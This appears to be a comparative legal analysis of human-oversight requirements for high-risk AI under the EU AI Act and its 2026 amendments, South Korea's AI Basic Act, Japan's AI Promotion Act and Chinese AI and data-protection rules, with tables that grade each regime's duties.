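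None of this requires a person to review any individual application. Under the AI Act alone, the bank could let the system refuse thousands of people automatically, provided that the system allowed effective oversight and a competent person oversaw it. The Act also doesn't give refused applicants a right to a new decision by a person. Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but any right to human intervention has to come from the GDPR.

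### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 requires prior human approval for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. A typical system compares faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second officer who simply countersigns the first one's conclusion would not meet this requirement.

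EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate in those areas. Police and border agencies are obvious users of the technology, so governments could remove the rule from many of the cases where a false match does the most damage.

The police would still face some limits. The European Commission's *Article 26* forbids them to base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on a match from recorded footage. When they use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must also request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need this authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

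### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also tell the people affected that it uses the system, whether the system makes decisions about them or only assists.

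Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes. This provision does not cover the duty to assign a competent overseer.

The Act does not set a number of overseers, a qualification or a minimum time per file, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A bank with 10,000 applications a month could therefore appoint a single officer and argue that one is enough. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) argues that the human in the loop needs a real job. The Act's requirement of "support" gives that argument some legal basis, since an officer who never has time to open a file arguably lacks the support she needs.

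Article 27 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also requires some deployers to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use, which must describe how human oversight will work. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score individuals' credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to produce an assessment.

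The bank's assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and how the bank will carry out human oversight in line with the provider's instructions. It must also explain what the bank will do if those risks occur, including how it will handle complaints. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval to start using the system.

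### Fines

Under Article 99, the fine for breaching Article 14 or Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a software supplier with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000.

The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit on fines to "small mid-caps", firms just too large to count as small or medium-sized. For such a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties fell from €15 million to €3 million, though the wording of the duties did not change.

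Article 99 does not list the impact assessment among the duties that carry this fine, so penalties for skipping it depend largely on national law. Under the amendments, however, the Commission's AI Office can fine the firms it supervises at the same level for a breach of any applicable provision. The Office supervises AI in very large online platforms and, with exceptions that include finance, systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

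Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Someone who is refused a loan can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no claim for damages. The chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Nobody can be penalised for breaching the oversight duties until those duties apply.

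### Evidence for the six items

The Act contains three duties that a coder can grade separately. The table gives the textual evidence for each.

| Item | Provider's design duty, Article 14(1)–(4) | Deployer's staffing duty, Article 26(2) | Two-person check, Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding; built-in measures "when technically feasible", abilities "as appropriate and proportionate" | Binding, without a qualifier | Binding, but EU or national law can lift it for police, migration, border and asylum uses |
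| Scope | Listed uses in eight areas and most regulated products; public and private bodies | Same | Remote biometric identification only |
| Timing | While the system is in use | While the system is in use | Before any action or decision based on a match |
| Power | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | "Authority", without a list of powers | Withholding confirmation blocks the decision |
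| Capability | The overseer must be able to understand the system, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Competence, training, authority and support | Competence, training and authority, for both people |
| Enforcement | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Same | Same |

The entries for force and power leave the most room for disagreement. One coder might read "as appropriate and proportionate" as qualifying the whole design duty, while another might note that the opening requirement of effective oversight has no such qualifier. Article 26 names no powers for the deployer's overseer, but the provider must have built the system with an override and a means of stopping it. A coder who reads Article 26 together with the provider's duty would therefore rate the deployer's duty higher on power than one who reads Article 26 alone.

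### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU published the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. It delayed those rules by sixteen months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change. The list of amendments has no entries between Articles 11 and 17 or between Articles 25 and 27, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes in Article 14. Other amendments affect who will have to comply.

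The delay has its largest effect through an exemption for older systems. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original cut-off for this exemption was 2 August 2026. It now moves with the new starting dates, so suppliers have longer to bring exempt systems to market.

According to the amending regulation's preamble, the date of a system's first unit determines whether later units are exempt. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of its scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so on a literal reading a bank that buys a copy in 2029 would not have to assign an overseer under Article 26 either. Systems intended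 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those intended for private firms have no final deadline.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, which makes the definition hard to apply. A provider that retrains its credit model every year could end up arguing with the authorities about whether the design is still the same.

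Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 14, but they need not reflect Article 26. The new rules may therefore require the maker of an AI-controlled press to build in human oversight without requiring the factory to assign a trained person to it.

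For other regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection. In those cases, it can limit the provider's duties, including those in Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

The Omnibus also softened Article 4, on staff training. Firms previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The change hardly affects people who oversee high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires them to be competent.

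### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

The Act relies on technical standards to turn its general requirements into detailed ones. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. By late October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

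The standard on human oversight has reached the draft stage. *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes an earlier plan to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one document. Oversight now has its own document, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector. DIN describes it as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will help the bank's supplier more than the bank.

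The Commission's guidelines are also late. Article 6 gave it until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, but it published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The final version is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). These guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate ones on the requirements and obligations.

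The Omnibus extended the mandate for those further guidelines to Article 26, so the Commission will have to explain deployers' duties as well as providers'. The Omnibus set no deadline for the guidance on Article 26. A bank that wants to know how much training an overseer needs therefore knows when the duty starts, but not when the Commission will explain it.

### Is Article 14 too vague to follow?

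Lawyers complain that the Act is hard to apply. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary in the Polish legal publication In Principle, finds the call for oversight clear in the Act's aims but much less clear in its specific duties. Article 14 does not define "effectively", "appropriate" or "proportionate". A supplier could give the officer an override button and a page of explanation, and still face a fine of millions of euros if an authority later decided that the explanation was too hard to understand.

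Some of the difficulty comes from the technology. The economist Johannes Walter told Andrews that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always tell how a model reached its result. A provider that cannot fully explain its model will struggle to show that an officer can "correctly interpret" the output.

The main reply is that a precise rule would suit few of the systems it covered. Article 14 applies to software that marks exams, scores borrowers and controls water supplies. A requirement to review each output within a day might work for loans, but an operator needs to stop a faulty pump within seconds. A stop button that is harmless in a credit department could also be dangerous in a waterworks, which is why the Act requires a halt "in a safe state". General wording also allows the requirement to be adapted as systems become more autonomous.

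This reply justifies duties that vary with the system, but not leaving each provider to guess how much oversight is enough. Standards can supply that detail for different kinds of system without a change in the law, so their lateness is a more serious problem than the wording of Article 14. Some of the article's requirements are already specific enough for an inspector to check, such as whether an officer can reverse a refusal, whether the system stops on command and whether two people confirmed a match.

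The vagueness will do most harm where nobody outside the company examines the design. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently require an assessment by an independent body before sale. Suppliers of credit scores, hiring tools and exam software will decide for themselves whether their oversight features are effective, and an authority may not check until the system has been used on thousands of people.

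## What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require?

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to keep it under "human management and supervision". The duty has applied since 22 January 2026, almost two years before the corresponding EU duties start. But the Act does not define supervision, and the ministry in charge cannot fine a business directly for neglecting it. In many cases a business can also avoid the duty by having a person make the decision.

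Lower-ranking texts give the details. A presidential decree binds firms, as the Act does. The Ministry of Science and ICT has also issued a technical notice, which Article 34 allows it only to recommend to firms, and guidelines, which have no legal force. One guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, explains the duties of businesses that provide high-impact AI and reproduces the relevant articles of the Act, the decree and the notice.

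Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 mainly promote the use of AI. According to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, the draft decree widens the definition of groups with poor access to AI and adds a procedure for identifying AI products that public buyers should consider first.

### Which systems are high-impact

Article 2 sets two conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* explains. The system must be capable of significantly affecting or endangering human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and the firm must use it in a listed area. The ten areas are:

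- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- healthcare;
- medical devices;
- nuclear safety;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests;
- decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening;
- transport;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public;
- the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school.

The government can add more by decree.

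A system's area depends on how it is used, not on the firm's industry. In the newspaper column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) points out that a car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is in the hiring area. Because the Act gives hiring and loans only as examples, he thinks the area could also include staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

Article 33 requires the business to check whether its system is high-impact before offering it. Lee Keun-woo advises firms to record their reasons even when they conclude that it is not, since a firm without a record cannot prove that it checked. A firm that is still unsure can ask the ministry for confirmation, but does not have to. The reply can take a long time, and according to Andrew Eichen, who analysed the decree and guidelines for the privacy association IAPP, it does not bind the courts.

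Under the ministry's classification guideline, a firm whose system is in a listed area must also assess how serious the risk is before deciding whether the system is high-impact. The assessment includes how many people the risk could affect, how often it might occur, what would happen if the system malfunctioned and how much a person actually intervenes. Eichen reads the guideline as generally excluding a system if someone with proper authority carefully reviews the substance of its output and makes the final decision. If the person merely signs off on the output, the system is more likely to be high-impact.

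Human involvement does not affect the status of medical devices, which depends on their class under a separate law on digital medical products. For decisions about individuals, the firm must consider whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights and whether the harm is reversible, as well as human involvement.

South Korea's human-involvement threshold is therefore easier to use than the EU's narrow exemption. A Korean lender whose officers really decide each application could usually treat its scoring system as outside the high-impact class, whereas in the EU the system would remain high-risk. But this part of the test comes from a non-binding guideline, and a court could give human involvement less weight when interpreting Article 2.

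### A hiring tool with an approval button

Suppose a manufacturer receives 600 job applications. One AI tool corrects spelling mistakes in the CVs, and another scores and ranks the applicants. The recruiter sees the top 30 names and clicks "approve", which rejects the other 570. Lee Keun-woo uses a similar pair of tools to explain the test. Both are used in hiring, but the spelling tool only helps a person judge, while the ranking tool in effect decides who is rejected.

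Lee Keun-woo doubts that the manufacturer could defend itself by saying its recruiter makes the final decision if she simply adopts the ranking and puts her name on the approval line. A screen with only an approval button could even count against the firm, because it leaves a record that the review was only a formality.

The firm would have a better case if the recruiter read the applications, understood why the tool had ranked them as it did and had the authority to invite someone from the bottom of the list. Many real arrangements fall in between. She might read the top 100 files and treat the score as one consideration among several, and the firm would then have to work out how much the score influenced the result. It could check its logs for how often she departed from the ranking, but a low figure would prove little, since a careful recruiter might agree with a good tool most of the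 time.

### Who has to comply

The Act binds "AI business operators", which can be companies, other organisations, individuals or public bodies. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others, so it roughly matches the provider in EU law. An AI-using operator uses a developer's AI to provide its own AI product or service. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (Lee Kwang-wook, 2026), a column on what the Act means for companies, gives the example of an online shop that uses a purchased language model in its customer-service chatbot.

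An AI-using operator under the Korean law differs from a deployer under the EU's, and the law firm Cooley warns that the two sets of categories do not correspond. Both Korean definitions depend on whether a business "provides" something. According to Lee Kwang-wook, a company does not become an AI-using operator just because its employees summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

The Act is less clear about firms that use AI internally to make decisions about outsiders. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that screens loans with a system it built itself. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, reports Kang as saying that the bank could argue it provides customers with loans, not AI. If so, the bank has no duty under the Act to supervise the system or tell applicants about it, and applicants who don't know about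 the system can hardly challenge it. Kang asked the government to rule out this reading, but did not claim that such banks are exempt.

The ministry's guideline is inconsistent about how to classify firms that buy an AI system. Its answers to common questions assume that a firm that buys a system and only operates it is an AI-using operator and needs a risk plan. A sample document for a hiring system also treats the vendor's corporate customers as AI-using operators. But an example about Viewinter, a real interview tool, describes the customers' recruiters as users, who have no supervision duty.

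Data-protection law closes part of the gap. Since 15 March 2024, people have had the right to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations, or to demand an explanation of it, according to the law firm Hwawoo's briefing *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치 기준」 행정예고* (2024). The right applies against whoever processes the personal data, so a bank that keeps its AI in-house must still honour it. It does not cover decisions in which a person takes part.

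### What supervision involves

Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to manage risks, prepare explanations of the system's results where technically feasible, protect users, ensure human management and supervision, and document these measures. The national AI committee can add measures. The article states the supervision requirement only in general terms and leaves the details to the decree.

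The decree requires an operator to publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system, either on its website or at its premises. Operators may omit trade secrets. For five years, they must also keep evidence of what they did. Neither the Act nor the decree sets a qualification for the supervisor or requires anyone to check individual decisions.

The ministry's notice is more specific. During development, operators should set criteria for when a person can intervene and provide a way, such as an emergency stop, to stop the system or change its operation immediately. Once it is running, they should plan regular checks for errors and declining performance, and provide training on what the system can do. The guideline divides this work as follows.

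| Task | AI developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to intervene | Sets criteria and builds in warnings that prompt human review | Applies the criteria and can pause, restart or partly disable the system |
| Making intervention possible | Builds error detection and an emergency stop | Gives staff the tools to diagnose problems and override the system |
| Regular checks | Names the people responsible and sets the intervals | Same |
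| Training | Trains AI-using operators | Teaches users about the system's abilities and limits |

In its answers to common questions, the ministry says firms need not watch the system around the clock. Depending on the risk, they can intervene constantly or only in exceptional cases, and they can assign supervision to existing staff alongside their other work. The ministry considers it more important that someone has clear authority to step in immediately and clear criteria for doing so.

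The guideline gives sample criteria for human involvement. If the system's confidence in a result is 85% and the firm requires 95%, a person can adjust the threshold to suit the situation. If the system reports that it cannot reach a judgment, a person writes the answer. For a financial transaction of 1 billion won or more, a person checks and approves the result before the transaction goes ahead. The guideline also cites Britain's NHS Business Services Authority, which extracts data automatically from about 54 million paper prescriptions a month and has people check the documents that fall below a set confidence level.

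Two other samples show how much freedom this leaves, since a firm could cite them to support either prior human approval or mere supervision. In the first, the system holds back decisions with serious effects, such as those on loans, until a human expert approves them. In the second, a hiring system reads CVs, conducts interviews and automatically makes the final choice of candidates, yet the vendor's instructions forbid customers to reject anyone solely on the system's result.

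As part of user protection, the ministry expects AI-using operators to let users object or ask for an explanation. The operator can respond by having an expert re-examine the decision or by just explaining the grounds for it, for example from the system's logs, so a rejected applicant might not get a new decision by a person.

An AI-using operator that has not substantially changed a system can rely on the developer's work for risk management, explanations and user protection. It must still supervise the system, even if the developer has built in a well-designed stop button. However, an operator can satisfy Article 34 through equivalent measures taken under certain other laws listed in the decree.

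To show compliance, firms compile what the ministry calls a safety and trust document. The guideline offers a template and a checklist with questions such as whether the AI-using operator can pause or restart the system. Firms can refer to existing internal records instead of filling in the template. The checklist is more useful for finding out whether an operator can intervene than whether anyone does when the system makes a mistake.

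In August 2026 the government also published national AI ethics principles, under which AI should support human judgment, not replace it. Developers should define the system's role, allow human intervention where necessary and guard against excessive reliance. For now, the principles do not change what Article 34 requires. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, director of an AI policy centre at Gachon University, as saying that "there are no sanctions for not following them". The government plans to add case-based guidance and checklists for individual sectors.

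### From investigation to fine

Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a firm. It can request data, inspect the firm and order it to correct a breach. Cooley notes that the ministry can also order a firm to suspend a service that threatens safety. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000.

Cooley lists the conduct that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about the AI, failing as a foreign firm to appoint a required representative in South Korea, defying a corrective order, and refusing an inspection. The list does not include failing to supervise a high-impact system. The Future of Privacy Forum also says that fines apply only to certain violations. The ministry could therefore fine a bank that named no supervisor and had no means of stopping its system only after the bank ignored an order to fix this.

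For a large bank, 30 million won is negligible, and complying with the order could easily cost more. An order to suspend the service would be more serious, provided the bank obeyed it.

Even these fines are on hold. When it presented the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. Counted from the day the Act took effect, the period runs until at least 22 January 2027. According to Lee Keun-woo, it also covers investigations, but the Act's duties still apply. Eichen points out that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this time. But if the ministry is holding back on investigations, it will probably find few breaches to correct.

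### Evidence for the six items

The table separates binding texts from those the ministry can only recommend, because a coder who counts both will rate the duty as stricter than one who counts only the binding texts.

| Item | Act and decree | Notice and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Operators "must" ensure human supervision; equivalent measures under certain other laws also count | The ministry can recommend the notice; the guidelines are not binding |
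| Scope | Ten areas, public and private operators; in-house use disputed | Real human review can take a system out of the high-impact class |
| Timing | Not specified | Intervention and regular checks during operation; prior approval only in some examples |
| Power | Not specified | Immediate stop or change of operation; correcting results |
| Capability | A named supervisor with published contact details | Training, and clear authority to intervene |
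| Enforcement | Corrective orders; up to 30 million won for defying one | Grace period on fines until at least January 2027 |

The Act and decree differ most from the notice on the supervisor's powers. They require a named supervisor but don't specify what that person must be able to do, while the notice calls for an emergency stop or something similar. The ministry drafted the notice to supply the details of Article 34, and under the Act it can only recommend that firms follow them, though "supervision" arguably already implies some ability to intervene.

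### Unclear scope and AI agents

At the November seminar, Kang also asked for clearer limits to the high-impact class. It is unclear whether the loan-screening example covers setting insurance premiums or automated investment, and whether the hiring example covers other personnel decisions. Kang wanted the government to make the answer predictable, not to include all of these uses. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may not be high-impact.

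Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, raised the problem of overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user in several steps. If a person checks only after an agent has finished, the damage may already have happened, but requiring approval for every step leaves little point in using an agent. Jeong proposed separating the actions that need prior approval from those an agent may take alone, and keeping records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. Jeong also argued that the Act does not adequately settle how developers and operators share responsibility or how victims get compensation.

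An emergency stop alone would not solve the problem Jeong raised, because an agent can complete a harmful transaction before anyone stops it. The guideline's approval rule for transactions of 1 billion won or more is closer to what Jeong proposed, but it is only a sample. Jeong also warned against adding rules merely because problems seem likely, and wanted the government to assess their social and economic effects first.

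The government responded that it would improve the Act to support business innovation, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from the day of the seminar. Work on revisions had begun earlier. In August the software industry group BSA mentioned this work in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), its comments on a draft safety notice, and asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the revision was complete. Supporting innovation could mean clearer definitions, which businesses also want, or lighter duties. The government's response does not settle whether a bank that built its own loan-screening system has to supervise it.

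## Do Japan and China require human oversight of AI?

Neither Japan nor China has a general requirement, like those in the EU and South Korea, that a person oversee high-risk AI. Japan's AI law promotes the technology and leaves precautions to voluntary guidance. China imposes many binding rules on AI companies, but most concern what a system may publish and how the state controls the company behind it. A bank in Tokyo can refuse loans without human involvement and not violate Japan's AI law. A bank in Shanghai can do the same, unless the applicant exercises the right under China's data-protection law to refuse a purely automated decision.

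### Cooperation without penalties in Japan

Article 7 is the only part of Japan's AI Promotion Act that deals with the responsibilities of ordinary businesses. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products and services or uses AI in business, according to Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). These businesses are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and they "must cooperate" with measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The Act does not mention a person who reviews a system's decisions or can stop it.

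Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor I Japan* (2025) treats both responsibilities as non-binding. The word "must" suggests that the duty to cooperate has some legal force, but this hardly matters for oversight. A firm could breach the duty only by refusing to cooperate with a particular government measure, and the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

Article 16 directs the government to gather information on AI, analyse cases where misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. The government then gives firms guidance, advice and information. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects almost everyone over fifty. Officials could study the case, advise the employer to have recruiters recheck the rejections, and warn other firms that use the tool, but they could not use the Act to fine the employer, order the recheck or shut the tool down.

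The Act also does not let officials search a firm or compel it to hand over records. Under Article 25, the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of ministers chaired by the prime minister, may ask outsiders to cooperate, but those who decline face no sanction.

The remaining pressure is publicity. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a "name and shame" mechanism, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* also takes the view that the government may disclose information publicly. The translated Act does not expressly provide for naming offenders, so that power would have to come from the closing phrase of Article 16, which allows "other necessary measures". Bad publicity would worry a software supplier that job applicants have never heard of much less than it might worry a high-street bank.

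### Human judgement in the Japanese guidelines

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. It doesn't specify their contents, so whether they mention human oversight depends on those norms and on the officials who draft the text. The OECD's AI principles, which Japan supports, call for safeguards that include human agency and oversight. The guidelines that the Strategic Headquarters adopted under Article 13 in December 2025 set out general principles, including a human-centred approach and precautions in proportion to risk. The government cannot punish a firm for departing from them.

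The AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries first published in April 2024, give companies more detail. The two passages most relevant to oversight in that first edition concern safety and fairness. On safety, it advises businesses to keep AI controllable by people, with monitoring and countermeasures where the severity and likelihood of harm warrant them. On fairness, it advises them to consider including human judgement at an appropriate point so that AI does not decide alone.

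For the Tokyo bank, the fairness passage could mean having an officer check refusals before they go out, or recheck a sample every month. Since the bank only has to "consider" this, it could also decide that it needs no officer.

The ministries released version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. According to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that compared the texts, most of the edits clarify terms rather than add obligations. A coder would still record the two passages as voluntary and applicable to every sector, with no fixed point at which a person should intervene. Controllability implies some power to correct or stop a system, but neither passage sets qualifications for the person who would use that power, and no authority can enforce either passage.

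### Is guidance enough?

An official outline of the Act from Japanese Law Translation states the aim of making Japan the friendliest country for developing and using AI. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) proposes replacing the debate over how much to regulate AI with one about "designing trust".

Supporters of guidance can point out that it is quick to update. Japan's ministries revised their business guidelines in 2025 and again in 2026. Over the same period, the EU waited for the standards meant to explain its binding oversight duty, then postponed the duty.

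They can also argue that existing law already requires human involvement where the danger is greatest. Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023, but the operator needs a permit and must assign someone to monitor the vehicles, remotely or on board. A general oversight duty would therefore add little for these services. In medicine, the health ministry has held since 2018 that a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis remains responsible for the final judgement.

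It would add a good deal for loans and jobs, though. Japan's data-protection law has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so if the Tokyo bank's system rejects an applicant, she has no general right to have a person review her case. She may never learn that a machine made the decision, and if she doesn't, she is unlikely to report it to the officials who study AI harms under Article 16. Voluntary guidance also most affects careful firms, which need it least. South Korea wants a strong AI industry too, and it made supervision binding, although its fines are on hold.

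The sector-law argument is therefore sound for transport and medicine but weak for most other decisions about individuals. Japan could still change its approach, because the Act requires the government to review it in light of international trends and take any further necessary measures, though it sets no date for the review.

### State supervision in China

Chinese AI regulations often mention supervision, usually of companies by officials. For example, under rules in force since July 2026, the provider of an app that offers users a virtual friend must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the app reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Officials review these reports every year. They can inspect a company that skipped its assessment and summon the head of a company whose service poses serious risks.

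No official in this procedure follows conversations as they happen or can take them over. Human oversight would require the company to have someone who can. State supervision may help bring that about, because the assessment must cover how the provider recognises and handles users in extreme distress, and officials can ask whether staff ever step in. But a state can supervise a company closely even if nobody monitors the company's AI system. Counting every Chinese clause that contains the word "supervision" would therefore greatly overstate the country's human oversight duties.

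### People at work in the 2023 measures

The Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They don't cover a bank's internal credit-scoring model, because it generates no such content and the public doesn't use it. Several provisions do require people to carry out tasks, according to the English copy of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

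Article 8 concerns the workers who label training data, for example by marking sample answers as acceptable or harmful. The provider must write clear labelling rules, train the workers and spot-check their accuracy. Their work shapes the model before it answers its first user. Article 12 covers a different kind of labelling, marking generated images and videos as AI-made, which software can do.

Article 14 applies when a provider discovers illegal content, so a chatbot's lawful but mistaken advice about a loan does not trigger it. Under the version on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the provider must stop generating or transmitting the content, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model, and report the case to the authorities. An employee might do all this, or an automatic filter might do most of it.

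Article 15, on complaints, comes closest to requiring review on request. Providers must offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, and report the outcome. The article does not require a person to handle the complaint or give anyone the power to change what the system did.

The measures therefore assign people tasks around the system but don't require anyone to oversee its decisions, so a coder has no oversight duty to grade. This fits their purpose. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes China's earlier AI regulations as focused on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection. Providers that break the measures face penalties under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws contain no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

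### Editors who can overrule an algorithm

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, require human intervention. Under Article 11, in AGORA's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, services that recommend content must set up "mechanisms for manual intervention" and ways for users to choose for themselves. The article links both to the duty to present information in line with mainstream values in prominent places such as front pages. A news app could comply by giving its editors a tool to move stories up the front page or remove them from it.

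This is a human oversight mandate, since a person must be able to change what the system decides while it runs. But the editor intervenes to promote approved content, while the overseer under the EU's AI Act intervenes to protect people's health, safety and rights. Article 11 also covers only the display of content. The provisions set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for breaching several other duties, but they leave breaches of Article 11 to other laws and rules.

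A wider duty may exist for delivery and ride-hailing companies. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) that algorithm audits in these industries now require a human override to prevent the software from exploiting workers. The article names no law that contains this requirement. The 2022 provisions protect these workers' pay and rest but do not mention an override.

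### The right to refuse an automated decision

A loan applicant in Shanghai has to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021. If an automated decision has a major effect on her rights and interests, Article 24 lets her demand an explanation, and she can refuse the decision if the bank made it solely by automated means. The bank can still automate its refusals until someone objects, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans such decisions.

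Article 24 does not specify what the bank must do next, but the most natural reading is that an officer must decide the application. The bank might instead argue that it can close the application, because the applicant has a right to refuse the automated decision but no express right to a human one. The article also sets no deadline and no qualification for the officer.

It also lets applicants refuse a decision only if the decision was made "solely" by automated means, but it does not define how much an officer has to do before applicants lose that right.

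The possible penalties are much heavier than those in China's AI rules. Authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for serious violations of the law. People can also sue a company that rejects their request.

Chinese authorities require a person to make the decisions in two fields, online medicine and the courts. The 2022 rules on online medical consultations forbid AI software to replace the doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions, which amounts to requiring a person's prior approval. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but may not decide cases in their place.

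### When a chatbot user is in danger

China came close to requiring a person to take over from a machine in its rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025), open for comment until 25 January 2026, required the system to send prepared messages of comfort and point to professional help if a user showed signs of a serious risk to life, health or property. If the user explicitly announced suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Mayer Brown (2026) describes this last step as "mandatory human operator takeover".

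Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026 and dropped the human takeover requirement. Article 13, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires the provider to intervene with necessary measures, such as offering help, and to promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact when a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, or has suffered or is about to suffer a major financial loss. The agencies also replaced human takeover with "intervention management" in the list of things that a safety assessment must cover.

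On a literal reading, software could now meet all the article's requirements by showing a helpline number and texting the user's mother. Article 9 requires providers to have content-management staff in proportion to the service's size and type, but it does not require those staff to join a conversation.

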